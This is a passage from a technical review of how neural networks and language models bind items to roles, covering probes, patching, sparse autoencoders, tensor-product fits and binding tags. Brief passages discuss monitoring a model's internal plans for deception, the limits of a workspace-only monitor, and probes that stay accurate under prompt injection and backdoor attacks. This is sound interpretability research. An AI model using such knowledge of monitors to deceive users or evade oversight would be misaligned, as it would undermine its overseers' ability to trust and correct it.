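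On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on the second but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

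*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but its control label never changes. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label, so the task doesn't test whether a probe could learn to use context.

A probe may also find information that the network never uses. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered 59.8% of links from a layer with random weights, although no part of a network had learned to use that layer's output. Control tasks can't detect whether a network uses the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, but a network can encode a property without relying on it.

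### Othello and the choice of variables

Probes can also miss structure, as happened with the Othello model described earlier. Othello is played on 64 squares, and placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the player's colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The study used 64 non-linear probes, one for each square, to look for a representation of the board, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). These probes predicted with high accuracy whether a square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network represented the board non-linearly.

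*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned this conclusion by changing the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. With these labels, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear-probe accuracy rises from 90.8% at the first of eight layers to 99.5% at the last three. Ownership is a natural variable because the rule for legal moves depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

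The choice of labels matters so much because colour is a product of two other variables. Let o be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then o × p, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network stores o and p along separate directions. A disc is black when o and p are equal and white when they differ. Any weighted sum of o and p averages zero over the two black cases and also over the two white cases, so no threshold on the sum can separate the colours. A non-linear probe can multiply o and p, which would explain how it read the colours so well.

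The 2023 work on linear representations also went beyond probing by adding and subtracting the ownership directions to change the model's internal board. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which is evidence that it uses these directions.

### Causal interventions

A causal intervention changes a representation inside a running network to see whether the output changes as predicted. The simplest common method is activation patching. Suppose a language model reads "Dogs chase cats. The animals doing the chasing are" and continues with "dogs". To find where it keeps the information about roles, a researcher can proceed as follows:

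1. Run the model on the same text with the animals swapped in the opening sentence, so that it continues with "cats", and save the vector at one layer and token, such as the full stop.
2. Run it on the original text, but replace the vector at the same layer and token with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers finish their computation, and check how far the prediction has moved from "dogs" towards "cats".
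4. Repeat this for other layers and tokens to map where a change affects the answer.

A large shift shows that the vector at that place influences the answer, but it doesn't show what the vector represents. For example, just before the model answers, the vector at the last token may already contain the chosen word, so patching it would change the answer even if it held nothing about who is chasing whom. A small shift doesn't prove that the vector lacks this information, because the model may also hold it at another token.

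*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines patching and probing by training probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. To control for this, the paper also trains probes on success labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, the average gap was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

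An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test an explicit hypothesis about the network's algorithm, for example that a certain part of the vector holds the agent of the sentence and nothing else. The researcher takes that part from a run on "wolves follow sheep" and inserts it into a run on "dogs chase cats". If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer that wolves are chasing cats. Neither original sentence describes this event, so an answer copied from either run would fail the test. The usual score is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

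The part that holds the agent needn't be a particular set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which directions to swap. It rotates the vectors, exchanges some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. This amounts to

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the learned directions. Suppose a network stores the agent in the sum of two numbers and something else in their difference. If the base vector is (4, 0) and the source vector is (1, 5), the sums are 4 and 6. The swap should give a vector with the source's sum of 6 and the base's difference of 4, which is (5, 1). Exchanging only the first number, or only the second, would change both the sum and the difference.

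Training adjusts the directions, but not the network, until the swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. The researcher then tests the directions on new pairs of inputs. Training the directions makes the method more powerful than patching whole vectors, but more likely to give misleading results. A search that rewards only the predicted output may find directions that can change the answer but play no part in normal processing. The swaps can also create vectors that the network would never produce on its own. Running the same search on random networks or unrelated tasks helps show how much of the success comes from the search itself.

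### Sparse autoencoders and lists of features

Probes and interchange interventions require a researcher to choose a variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a representation h from a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero on any one input:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + a constant

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of one feature. The autoencoder computes the strengths from h, usually with one matrix followed by a ReLU. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once. The researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "dogs".

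An autoencoder produces a list of active features, and a list of "dogs", "cats" and "chase" fits both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". The autoencoder may still preserve the roles, however. If a network combines two items by matrix binding, Wattenberg and Viégas expect an autoencoder to find two directions for every basic feature, one for each position. They call the duplicates echo features. A researcher who named both directions for dogs "dogs" would discard the role, and might also believe that the network has twice as many concepts as it does.

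The opposite error is to miss relational information altogether, for example by discarding the arbitrary labels that link tokens because they look like noise. Wattenberg and Viégas derived both warnings from idealised networks and left open how far real networks behave this way. They mention one possible case of echoes, an autoencoder that seemed to find a large family of features for predicted next words.

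### Testing the verbalizable workspace

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues proposed another way to turn vectors into readable lists. For every token in a model's vocabulary, their J-lens finds the direction in the residual stream that, on average, most directly raises the model's score for producing that token. A few of these directions are active at any moment, and together they form what Gurnee and colleagues call the verbalizable workspace. It accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in the model's vectors. Researchers have proposed using it to monitor what a model is planning before it writes anything. However, a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace distinguishes the two.

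Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They wrote groups of four sentences that vary a person's role and position separately:

- The doctor treated the lawyer.
- The lawyer was treated by the doctor.
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer.
- The lawyer treated the doctor.

The doctor is the agent in the first two sentences and the patient in the last two. In each pair of sentences, the doctor comes first in only one, so word order alone doesn't determine the role. The main test used 2,400 sentences built from three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger.

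Linear probes then predicted the role from the vector at the end of the sentence. The table gives their accuracy; guessing would score 50%. The "remainder" is the stream minus its workspace part, and the random control has as many dimensions as the workspace part.

| Read from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
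| Random control | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Probes can easily read the roles from the stream, and removing the workspace makes little difference. Probes on the workspace alone do slightly worse than probes on the random control, and this was still true with non-linear probes. A monitor that read only the workspace would probably confuse the two plans to deceive with each other, although one that read the model's full vectors could distinguish them.

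The near-perfect scores apply only to pairs of people that the probe saw in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy on the full stream at the end of the sentence fell to about 28%, well below chance. At the token for the person, it was 59–64%, compared with 51–52% for the workspace. The high scores therefore don't show that the models represent "agent" the same way for every person. The probes may partly have learned something closer to "doctor as agent". With only three pairs, the comparison is also rough. On Qwen3.6-27B, the random control transferred better (71%) than the full stream that contains it (59%), which suggests that the full-stream probe had fitted details of the training pairs.

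To test whether the models use the workspace, Dawlah and colleagues removed its ten most active directions at one layer. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, doing this at the person's token cut accuracy on questions such as "Who treated someone?" from 99% to 74%. Accuracy on a control question, which asked who matched a professional description, stayed at 92%. Removing random directions barely affected the roles, and two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no effect.

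Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no damage. Gemma-3-12B is harder to classify because its accuracy fell on both roles (from 88% to 74%) and the control question, and the two questions weren't equally difficult to begin with. Dawlah and colleagues had decided in advance not to count such cases, so they report damage in one model of three. The damaged model is the only one with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), and it is also larger than the other Gemma. They can't tell which difference matters, and suggest repeating the test on the 27B Gemma without instruction tuning. The drop in Gemma-3-12B also makes it less certain that the test affects the two Gemmas differently.

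They also tried to change the roles by adding a fitted direction to the stream. In both Gemma models this made the answer "doctor" more or less likely, but it didn't alter the difference between sentences with the doctor as agent and as patient any more than controls did, including one that used the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. This failure is weak evidence, because a check on the editing method failed in all three models. Swapping the workspace parts for "doctor" and "nurse" should have changed the answer noticeably, but it moved the probability by less than half a percentage point. Dawlah and colleagues propose a better check, which is to patch in the full vector from the sentence with the opposite roles. This would show how large an effect a successful edit can have at that point.

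## Do trained networks pair items with positions in a systematic way?

To test whether a whole vector consists of fillers paired with roles, researchers can rebuild it from those pairs and check whether the network still works with the rebuilt version. This is a stronger test than probing, because a probe can find the subject of a sentence even if the subject accounts for only a small part of the vector. R. Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky introduced a method for doing this, called DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"), in 2019 for recurrent networks and for models that turn sentences into vectors. In 2020, Paul Soulos and three of the same researchers added a way to edit representations and a version of the method that learns the roles by itself. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to a much wider range of networks,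 including seven large language models.

### How DISCOVER works

Take a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half, the encoder, reads the list and produces a single vector. The other half, the decoder, writes the output from that vector alone, so the vector has to contain both the letters and their order. DISCOVER tests whether the vector holds them as a tensor product:

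1. Choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be "first", "second" and "third".
2. Fit a linearly transformed tensor product, h = W vec(T) + b, to the encoder's vectors. Training adjusts W, b and the filler and role vectors until h is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each list. The network itself doesn't change.
3. For new lists, compute h from the letters and give it to the decoder in place of the encoder's vector.
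4. Count how often the decoder still produces the entire correct output.

A recurrent network's encodings can easily fail to fit a tensor product, because a tensor product obeys strict rules that the network's design doesn't enforce. For example, if the roles count from the left, replacing an initial Q with V must change the vector h by the same amount in every list, so h(V M Z) = h(Q M Z) − h(Q S) + h(V S).

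The researcher has to supply the roles, and a wrong guess can make a structured network look unstructured. McCoy and colleagues compared five schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from last | 2nd and 3rd from last | 3rd and 2nd from last | 4th and last |
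| Wickelroles (the two neighbours) | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

For the reversing network, the bidirectional scheme scored at least 99.98% in all ten training runs. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first.

Bidirectional roles include an item's position counted from each end of the sequence, so a fitted model that uses them can reproduce either one-way scheme. A high score shows that the fitted model captures everything the decoder needs, but the network may be using simpler roles. McCoy and colleagues didn't try to simplify the successful models as far as possible, because they wanted to know whether any tensor product would fit.

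### Networks that manipulate letters

McCoy and colleagues then trained four kinds of network on three tasks: copying a list of up to six letters, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends, which turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. Besides the recurrent network, they used a multi-layer perceptron (a stack of layers that receives the whole list at once), a standard transformer, and a "bottleneck" transformer they designed. The decoder of a standard transformer can read a separate vector for each letter, so there may be little binding to find. The bottleneck transformer's decoder can read only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

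With bidirectional roles, the average score was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the bottleneck transformer trained on reversing. Left-to-right roles generally suited copying and right-to-left roles suited reversing, while most interleaving networks needed both.

The bag-of-words scheme failed on all three tasks, as expected, because each depends on order. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the input order is irrelevant, the scheme worked fairly well. Networks thus seem to represent order mainly when the task requires it. The sorting networks were also harder to fit, and the best scheme for the standard transformer reached only 87.1%. These networks may use a combination of roles that nobody tried, or follow a tensor product only roughly.

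A more flexible model doesn't always fit better. Wickelroles fit worse than bidirectional positions on all three order-dependent tasks, even though they have 729 possible roles and bidirectional positions have only 21.

### Vectors at the end of a sentence

In the language models, McCoy and colleagues studied the vector at the full stop. They first checked what it contains by training a separate small transformer for each of the seven models to reproduce the preceding text, word for word, from that vector alone. These transformers made no mistakes on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They typically correctly reproduced more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of complex sentences with features such as passives and subordinate clauses.

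They then gave these decoders vectors from fitted tensor products. For simple sentences, the roles "subject", "verb" and "object" gave perfect results. For lists, bidirectional positions did about as well as the real vectors. A scheme in which each noun's role was the previous noun did much worse, although it had 301 roles instead of 12.

In complex sentences, the subject doesn't always come at the same position, so these sentences can help distinguish roles based on word order from roles based on grammar. Bidirectional positions consistently worked better than roles that described each word's place in the dependency tree. This might have been because the decoders had to write out the words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new ones to write out parse trees, but positions still worked better. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to record mainly the order of the words, from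 which a decoder can work out the grammar. This doesn't contradict the structural probe, which found grammatical distances between the vectors of individual words.

The decoders for complex sentences also did better with the tensor products than with the real vectors on which they had trained. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the decoder's accuracy was 0.71 on real vectors and 0.96 on the tensor products. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors follow the tensor product structure imperfectly, and that the decoder learned to rely on this structure despite the noise. This is plausible, but DISCOVER computes its vector from the actual words and positions, while the model may have lost some of that information before reaching the full stop. The higher score therefore shows that the decoder can read the idealised code, but not that the model's own vector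 contains enough information to identify 96% of the sentences.

Because the decoders are additional networks, these experiments also can't show whether the language models use the structure themselves.

### Six tasks in one language model

To find out, McCoy and colleagues put fitted vectors back into GPT-OSS while it worked. Its tasks were:

- arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms with four possible conclusions
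- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning a sentence into the passive
- turning a sentence into the present tense
- turning a sentence into a question

They replaced the vectors of the input tokens at all 25 layers, leaving only the fixed wording of the prompts, and checked whether GPT-OSS still gave the right answer.

The best scheme in all six tasks assumed that each token's vector holds that token and every earlier one, and it used task-specific roles such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter of the list x". Each role combines the place of the stored word with the place of the token whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun". With these roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. GPT-OSS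 scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and more than 96% on the rest.

Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so GPT-OSS seems to pack several pairs into one vector. It also appears to combine the pairs late. Each fitted vector is a sum with one term per token, and no term depends on two numbers together, as the product of −6 and 3 does. GPT-OSS presumably multiplies the numbers at the tokens after the input, where McCoy and colleagues left its vectors unchanged.

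There are several reasons for caution. McCoy and colleagues wrote the rules for assigning roles by hand, and all the inputs came from templates or small grammars. Ordinary text would need far more roles, and it is often unclear what they should be. In five of the six tasks, the winning scheme also had the most roles, although McCoy and colleagues present evidence that this wasn't why it won. They studied only GPT-OSS in this way because the experiments took more than 3,000 hours on high-end processors.

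DISCOVER also doesn't explain how GPT-OSS produces these vectors. GPT-OSS's layers have no operation that multiplies a filler by a role, but its attention heads could produce a sum of the same form through something close to matrix binding.

### Editing one pair at a time

Replacing a whole vector shows that the replacement contains enough information, but not that the network treats each pair as a separate part. Constituent surgery, the editing method from 2020, tests this by changing one pair. To turn the representation of Q M Z into that of Q M U, one subtracts the fitted term for Z in third position and adds the term for U:

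h_new = h(Q M Z) − W vec(f_Z r₃ᵀ) + W vec(f_U r₃ᵀ)

Here h(Q M Z) is the network's real vector. The edit usually changes every number in this vector slightly. A network that reverses its input should then output U M Q.

McCoy and colleagues found that such edits almost always worked in the letter networks that use a single vector, and also worked well on the full-stop vectors. In GPT-OSS, the researchers tested 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with an average success rate of 90.3%. For example, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. This kind of edit succeeded 97.8% of the time.

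Edits can also move a word to a different role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues removed "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, these edits worked for 98.0% of adjectives, 95.8% of relative clauses and 89.2% of prepositional phrases. GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to its residual stream, so the edits can't simply be changing a built-in position label. In another test on passives and tenses, edits based on sentence structure succeeded, while edits based only on word order mostly failed.

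These edits usually covered many tokens, because the scheme assumes that later tokens also store the word. Editing only the word's own token worked almost as well for changing a filler but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's token and to spread information about structure across more tokens.

Constituent surgery avoids one weakness of distributed alignment search because its approximation is fitted only to match the network's vectors closely, not to make edits succeed.

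### Testing pairs that the fitted model has not seen

Edits can succeed even if a network has a separate feature for every pairing. If the network gave "cats as subject" and "cats as object" unrelated directions and represented a sentence by adding up the directions for its pairings, a researcher could still subtract one and add the other. DISCOVER could also fit such a network, at least in the experiment on simple sentences, where the filler vectors had 100 dimensions and there were only 96 words.

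McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some letter-position pairs out of the data used to fit DISCOVER. For example, the data might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but no list with C in third place. DISCOVER can still predict the representation of C in third place if the network combines letters and positions by a general rule, but not if every pairing has its own unrelated direction.

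DISCOVER could still get some answers right by elimination. Suppose a list contains three pairs that it has never seen. If it places the other letters correctly, three letters and three positions remain. There are six ways to match them, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With n unseen pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which falls to 1/120 for five pairs. With one unseen pair, elimination always works, so only lists with several unseen pairs are informative.

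The fitted models did much better than this baseline in almost every case, including on the full-stop vectors of all seven language models. The exceptions were the transformer trained on interleaving and GPT-OSS on one of its six tasks, arithmetic. Some of the letter networks also varied a lot between training runs. Failure to beat the baseline doesn't prove that a network gives each pairing its own direction, since noise could have the same effect. To check the method, McCoy and colleagues applied it to networks whose codes they knew. It generalised to unseen pairs only when the code was systematic.

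This is the best evidence so far that networks reuse parts, but a network could still have special features for some common pairings in addition to the general rule. Holographic codes and matrix binding would also pass this test, because they bind every filler to a role in the same way. The missing pairs were withheld only from DISCOVER. The networks had been trained on them, so the test doesn't show how a network would handle a combination that is new to it.

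This result can be reconciled with Dawlah and colleagues' finding that probes for agent and patient transferred poorly to a new pair of people, because the tests differed. Their probes were tested on people who were not in the training data, while DISCOVER had to predict familiar words in unfamiliar roles and could learn each role from many different words.

### Why other methods work on the same vectors

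If a network's vectors are approximately tensor products, several other findings about those vectors follow mathematically. Zhang and McCoy derived four of these findings and tested each derivation with fitted tensor products. They used lists of six numbers for recurrent networks and, for larger models, sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs.

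The simplest derivation concerns analogies, familiar from single words such as "king" and "queen", in which subtracting one vector from another captures a relationship. If a sentence's vector is a linearly transformed tensor product, then

h(dogs chase cats) − h(wolves chase cats) = W vec((f_dogs − f_wolves) r_agentᵀ)

The constant b and the terms for "chase" and "cats" appear in both vectors, so they cancel. What remains depends only on the two agents. The difference between "dogs follow sheep" and "wolves follow sheep" must therefore be the same, which gives

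h(dogs chase cats) − h(wolves chase cats) + h(wolves follow sheep) = h(dogs follow sheep)

In the recurrent networks, the vector closest to the calculated one was the correct answer 99.2% of the time. The test was fairly strict because Zhang and McCoy left the input lists among the candidates. Differences calculated from the fitted tensor products did at least as well as differences between real vectors. In the embedding model ModernBERT, which turns a text into one vector, the calculated differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the real ones, where 1 means the same direction.

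For linear probes, the derivation has three steps: undo W, unbind the role, and compare the result with each known filler. In symbols,

scores = F mat(W⁺(h − b)) uⱼ

Here W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, "mat" turns the long vector back into a matrix, uⱼ is the unbinding vector for role j, and each row of F is a filler vector. Every step is linear, so the whole calculation is a linear probe. The subject and object probes use the same F and differ only in uⱼ.

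Probes calculated in this way were often nearly as accurate as trained ones. On Qwen3-8B, the calculated probe for the subject scored 99.7% and the trained one 99.9%. On ModernBERT the gap was wider, at 89.6% and 99.3%. In one of the recurrent networks that reverse lists, both kinds of probe identified the first number less than 60% of the time. The network's own decoder never made a mistake, and almost never made one when given the fitted vectors, so the information was present even though a linear readout couldn't reliably recover it.

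Undoing W is the least certain step. For most of the recurrent networks, W compresses 4,096 numbers into 256, so no exact inverse exists. Zhang and McCoy tuned an approximate inverse on a sample of the network's vectors and found that it often works, but they have no principled explanation for why it does.

A sparse autoencoder can be built from the same formula. Using a single filler instead of all of F gives a score for one pair, such as "chef as object", and a ReLU removes negative scores. The encoder has one such feature for every pair. These constructed autoencoders accounted for 92–99% of the variation in the vectors. This explains how an autoencoder can produce a list of apparently separate features even if the network builds them from shared parts, as Wattenberg and Viégas had warned.

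The derivation for activation patching uses the same cancellation as the one for analogies. Two prompts that differ only in their subject should have vectors that differ by W vec((f₁ − f₂) r_subjectᵀ). Zhang and McCoy used this difference to calculate one of the vectors instead of running the model a second time. In all three language models, the effects of patching with real and calculated vectors correlated above 0.999 across layers and tokens. The correlation is probably this high partly because patching has little effect at many layers and tokens, whichever vector is used.

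The table shows how much of the variation in the real vectors the tensor products captured (R²):

| Networks | R² |
|---|---|
| Six recurrent networks | 0.83–0.99 (mean 0.94) |
| Three embedding models | 0.90–0.94 |
| Three language models, at the full stop | 0.64–0.74 |

The recurrent networks' decoders produced the right output from the fitted vectors 99.97% of the time, so the part that the tensor products missed hardly affected their behaviour. The lower figures for language models are harder to interpret. Zhang and McCoy suggest that training never specifically prepares the vector at the full stop to represent a sentence. But the test sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, and a language model computes the same vector each time it reads the same sentence. Apart from errors in the fitting, the missing 26–36% must therefore depend on combinations of words. For example,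 the contribution of "chef" might change with the verb, which a sum of separate pairs can't represent.

The four derivations would also work for a code with an unrelated feature for every pairing of item and position, so they don't show that networks reuse parts. Zhang and McCoy also ran an exploratory test with some pairs left out, and report that the fitted models generalised to those pairs.

### Tensor product probes on an Othello model

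DISCOVER predicts the vector from the items. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) did the reverse in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, reading the items out of the vector. They returned to the transformer trained on Othello games, treating the 64 squares as roles and the states "mine", "yours" and "empty" as fillers.

Ordinary linear probes use a separate direction for each combination of square and state, or 64 × 3 = 192 in all. The tensor product probe first applies a linear map M to turn the network's vector h into a small matrix B. It then scores each combination as

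score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

with one vector rₛ for each square and one vector f_c for each state. It therefore has to use the same three state vectors on every square. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, it reached 99% accuracy, the same as the linear probes, with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304.

Lee and colleagues also used the parts of the tensor product probe to calculate directions close to those of the linear probes. With 64 numbers per square, the match was almost perfect, but this is mathematically trivial because the probe can then store all the linear directions in a different form. With 56 numbers per square, the probe can no longer store them all, yet the directions were still very similar.

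To test whether any compressed probe would do as well, they reduced the linear probes to their most important directions. With the same number of parameters as the tensor product probe, the reduced probes' accuracy fell to 85%, and they needed about 50% more parameters to get back to 99%. They conclude that the tensor product captures structure beyond compression. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because it was trained at its final size while the linear probes were reduced after training. The two are also closer in the number of dimensions they read, which is 52 × 2 = 104 for the tensor product probe and 120 for the reduced linear probes.

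Lee and colleagues also edited the model's internal board by changing the state of one or more squares. The model's predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the edited board with almost no errors. Edits with linear probes worked just as well, so the result confirms that the information affects the model's moves but doesn't favour the tensor product. They also tried a range of edit strengths for every test position, which made success more likely.

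Their most informative control replaced the model's vectors with artificial ones. They gave each combination of square and state its own random vector and represented a board as the sum of the 64 vectors that described it. The vectors for different combinations had no shared parts, yet a tensor product probe still reached 99% accuracy. High accuracy with such a probe is therefore no evidence that a network binds systematically.

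The learned vectors for the squares provide better evidence of shared structure. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board, far more than in the controls. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random code. The model therefore seems to represent nearby squares in related ways. This doesn't show that "mine" has the same representation on every square. Showing that would require a test with some combinations of square and state left out. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and states.

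## How do language models keep track of which things go together in a passage?

Tensor products let one vector hold several items, but a transformer can also leave the items at separate tokens and mark which ones belong together. For example, a model might be given the passage "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key. Who has the key?" It may have learned all these words in training, but it can't have learned then that Bob has this key, so it has to record the pairing in its vectors as it processes the passage.

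### Binding tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. Ann and the cup get tag 1, and Bob and the key get tag 2. To answer the question, the model looks for the person with the same tag as the key. Each tag is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the item:

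vector at "Bob" = f(Bob) + p₂

vector at "key" = g(key) + q₂

Here p₂ and q₂ both stand for tag 2, but they can be different vectors. Addition works in this case because each token holds only one item and one tag. It can't bind several pairs within one vector.

Feng and Steinhardt mainly studied Llama 30B, using passages that placed two people in the capitals of two countries. They first replaced a token's vectors at every layer with those from another passage. In our example, the other passage might be "Cara has the map, Dan has the pen". Replacing the vectors at "key" with those at "pen" should make the model answer "pen" when asked what Bob has, because "pen" also carries tag 2. The model's answers followed this pattern.

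The position of items in the text seems to have little effect on how the model matches them. Llama encodes position separately from the tokens' vectors, when attention heads compare tokens, so Feng and Steinhardt could swap the positions of the two people while keeping their vectors. This barely changed the answers. Swapping the countries' positions caused only a small shift, which they attribute to a general preference for later items.

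A more direct test edits only the tags. Subtracting the first object's vector from the second's and averaging over many passages should cancel the objects' identities and leave q₂ − q₁. Adding this difference at "cup" and subtracting it at "key" exchanges the tags, so the model should now answer that Ann has the key. In the capitals task, this exchange reduced accuracy, measured against the original pairing, from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the tags on both people and countries restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the original pairs matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

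The tags seem to be points in a continuous subspace rather than items from a fixed list, and any two points seem able to distinguish two pairs if they are far enough apart. In Llama 13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and replaced them with weighted combinations of known ones. The model answered accurately when the new tags were far apart, but confused the pairs when the tags were close together.

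Tags also transferred between tasks. With three people and three countries, accuracy was 88% using tags from the task itself, 80% using tags from a task about fruit, 71% using tags from one about coloured shapes, and 47% using tags from short biographies. Random tags gave 31%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The edits worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism instead of binding tags.

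*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It estimates the tags from half of the entities and swaps them in questions about the other half, so the edit can't depend on particular words.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags are arranged in an orderly way, although arbitrary tags would only need to be far apart. They used passages that put seven objects in seven lettered boxes, for example coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and collected the vectors for the box named in the question. In the middle layers, these vectors varied most along a direction that matched the order in which the passage mentioned the boxes.

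Moving the vector for Box Z along this direction changed the answer. In one example, the correct answer was "coffee", but after one to six steps along the direction, Llama 2 7B answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". These are the next objects in the list, except that the model repeated "map" and skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues suggest this happened because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over another.

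This order isn't the same as token position. Adding filler words before the passage moved every box to a later token but hardly changed the value along this direction. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's position test, because a model can work out the order once and store it in the vectors, where later changes to the position signal don't affect it.

The direction also doesn't represent the relation itself. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the passages so that the objects and boxes were "scattered around", the direction still matched their order almost as closely. Models seem to record order whether or not two things belong together, and then use it to match pairs. The passages were all artificial, and because the study looked only at vectors in the question, it doesn't explain how a model builds its record of the order while reading.

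An index for the order of entities can't by itself distinguish what Bob owns from what he wants. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies passages with several relations for each entity and finds a second index, for the relation. The two indices form a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation. For example, if a brush is the second entity and the place it was designed is the second relation, the cell for that combination contains the answer, "France".

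### Reading propositions from binding

If matching tags show which items belong together, researchers can use them to read complete statements from a model's vectors. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* for passages such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their method uses probes to find the names and occupations at individual tokens. It then compares these tokens in the binding subspace, where "Greg" should be close to "nurse" and far from "physicist", and outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

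Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The probes remained accurate in three situations where the models' answers did not reflect the passage: gender bias, prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input) and backdoor attacks (a trigger planted during training makes the model misbehave). The researchers conclude that models often represent a passage correctly but answer unfaithfully. A monitor using these probes would preserve pairings, whereas Dawlah and colleagues could barely read who did what to whom from the verbalizable workspace. However, the tests in the 2024 version of the paper used a closed world with a finite set of predicates and properties, so the method would need new probes to report a relation outside that set.

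### Pointers, addresses and beliefs

Matching tags does not explain how information gets from "Bob" to the end of the question, where the model has to answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called a lookback. In our example, the model marks Bob as the second person. The token "Bob" holds both this mark, which is the address, and the name itself, which is the payload. The model also copies the mark to the final token of the question, where it acts as a pointer. An attention head compares the pointer with the addresses of earlier tokens, finds the match at "Bob" and copies the name to the final token.

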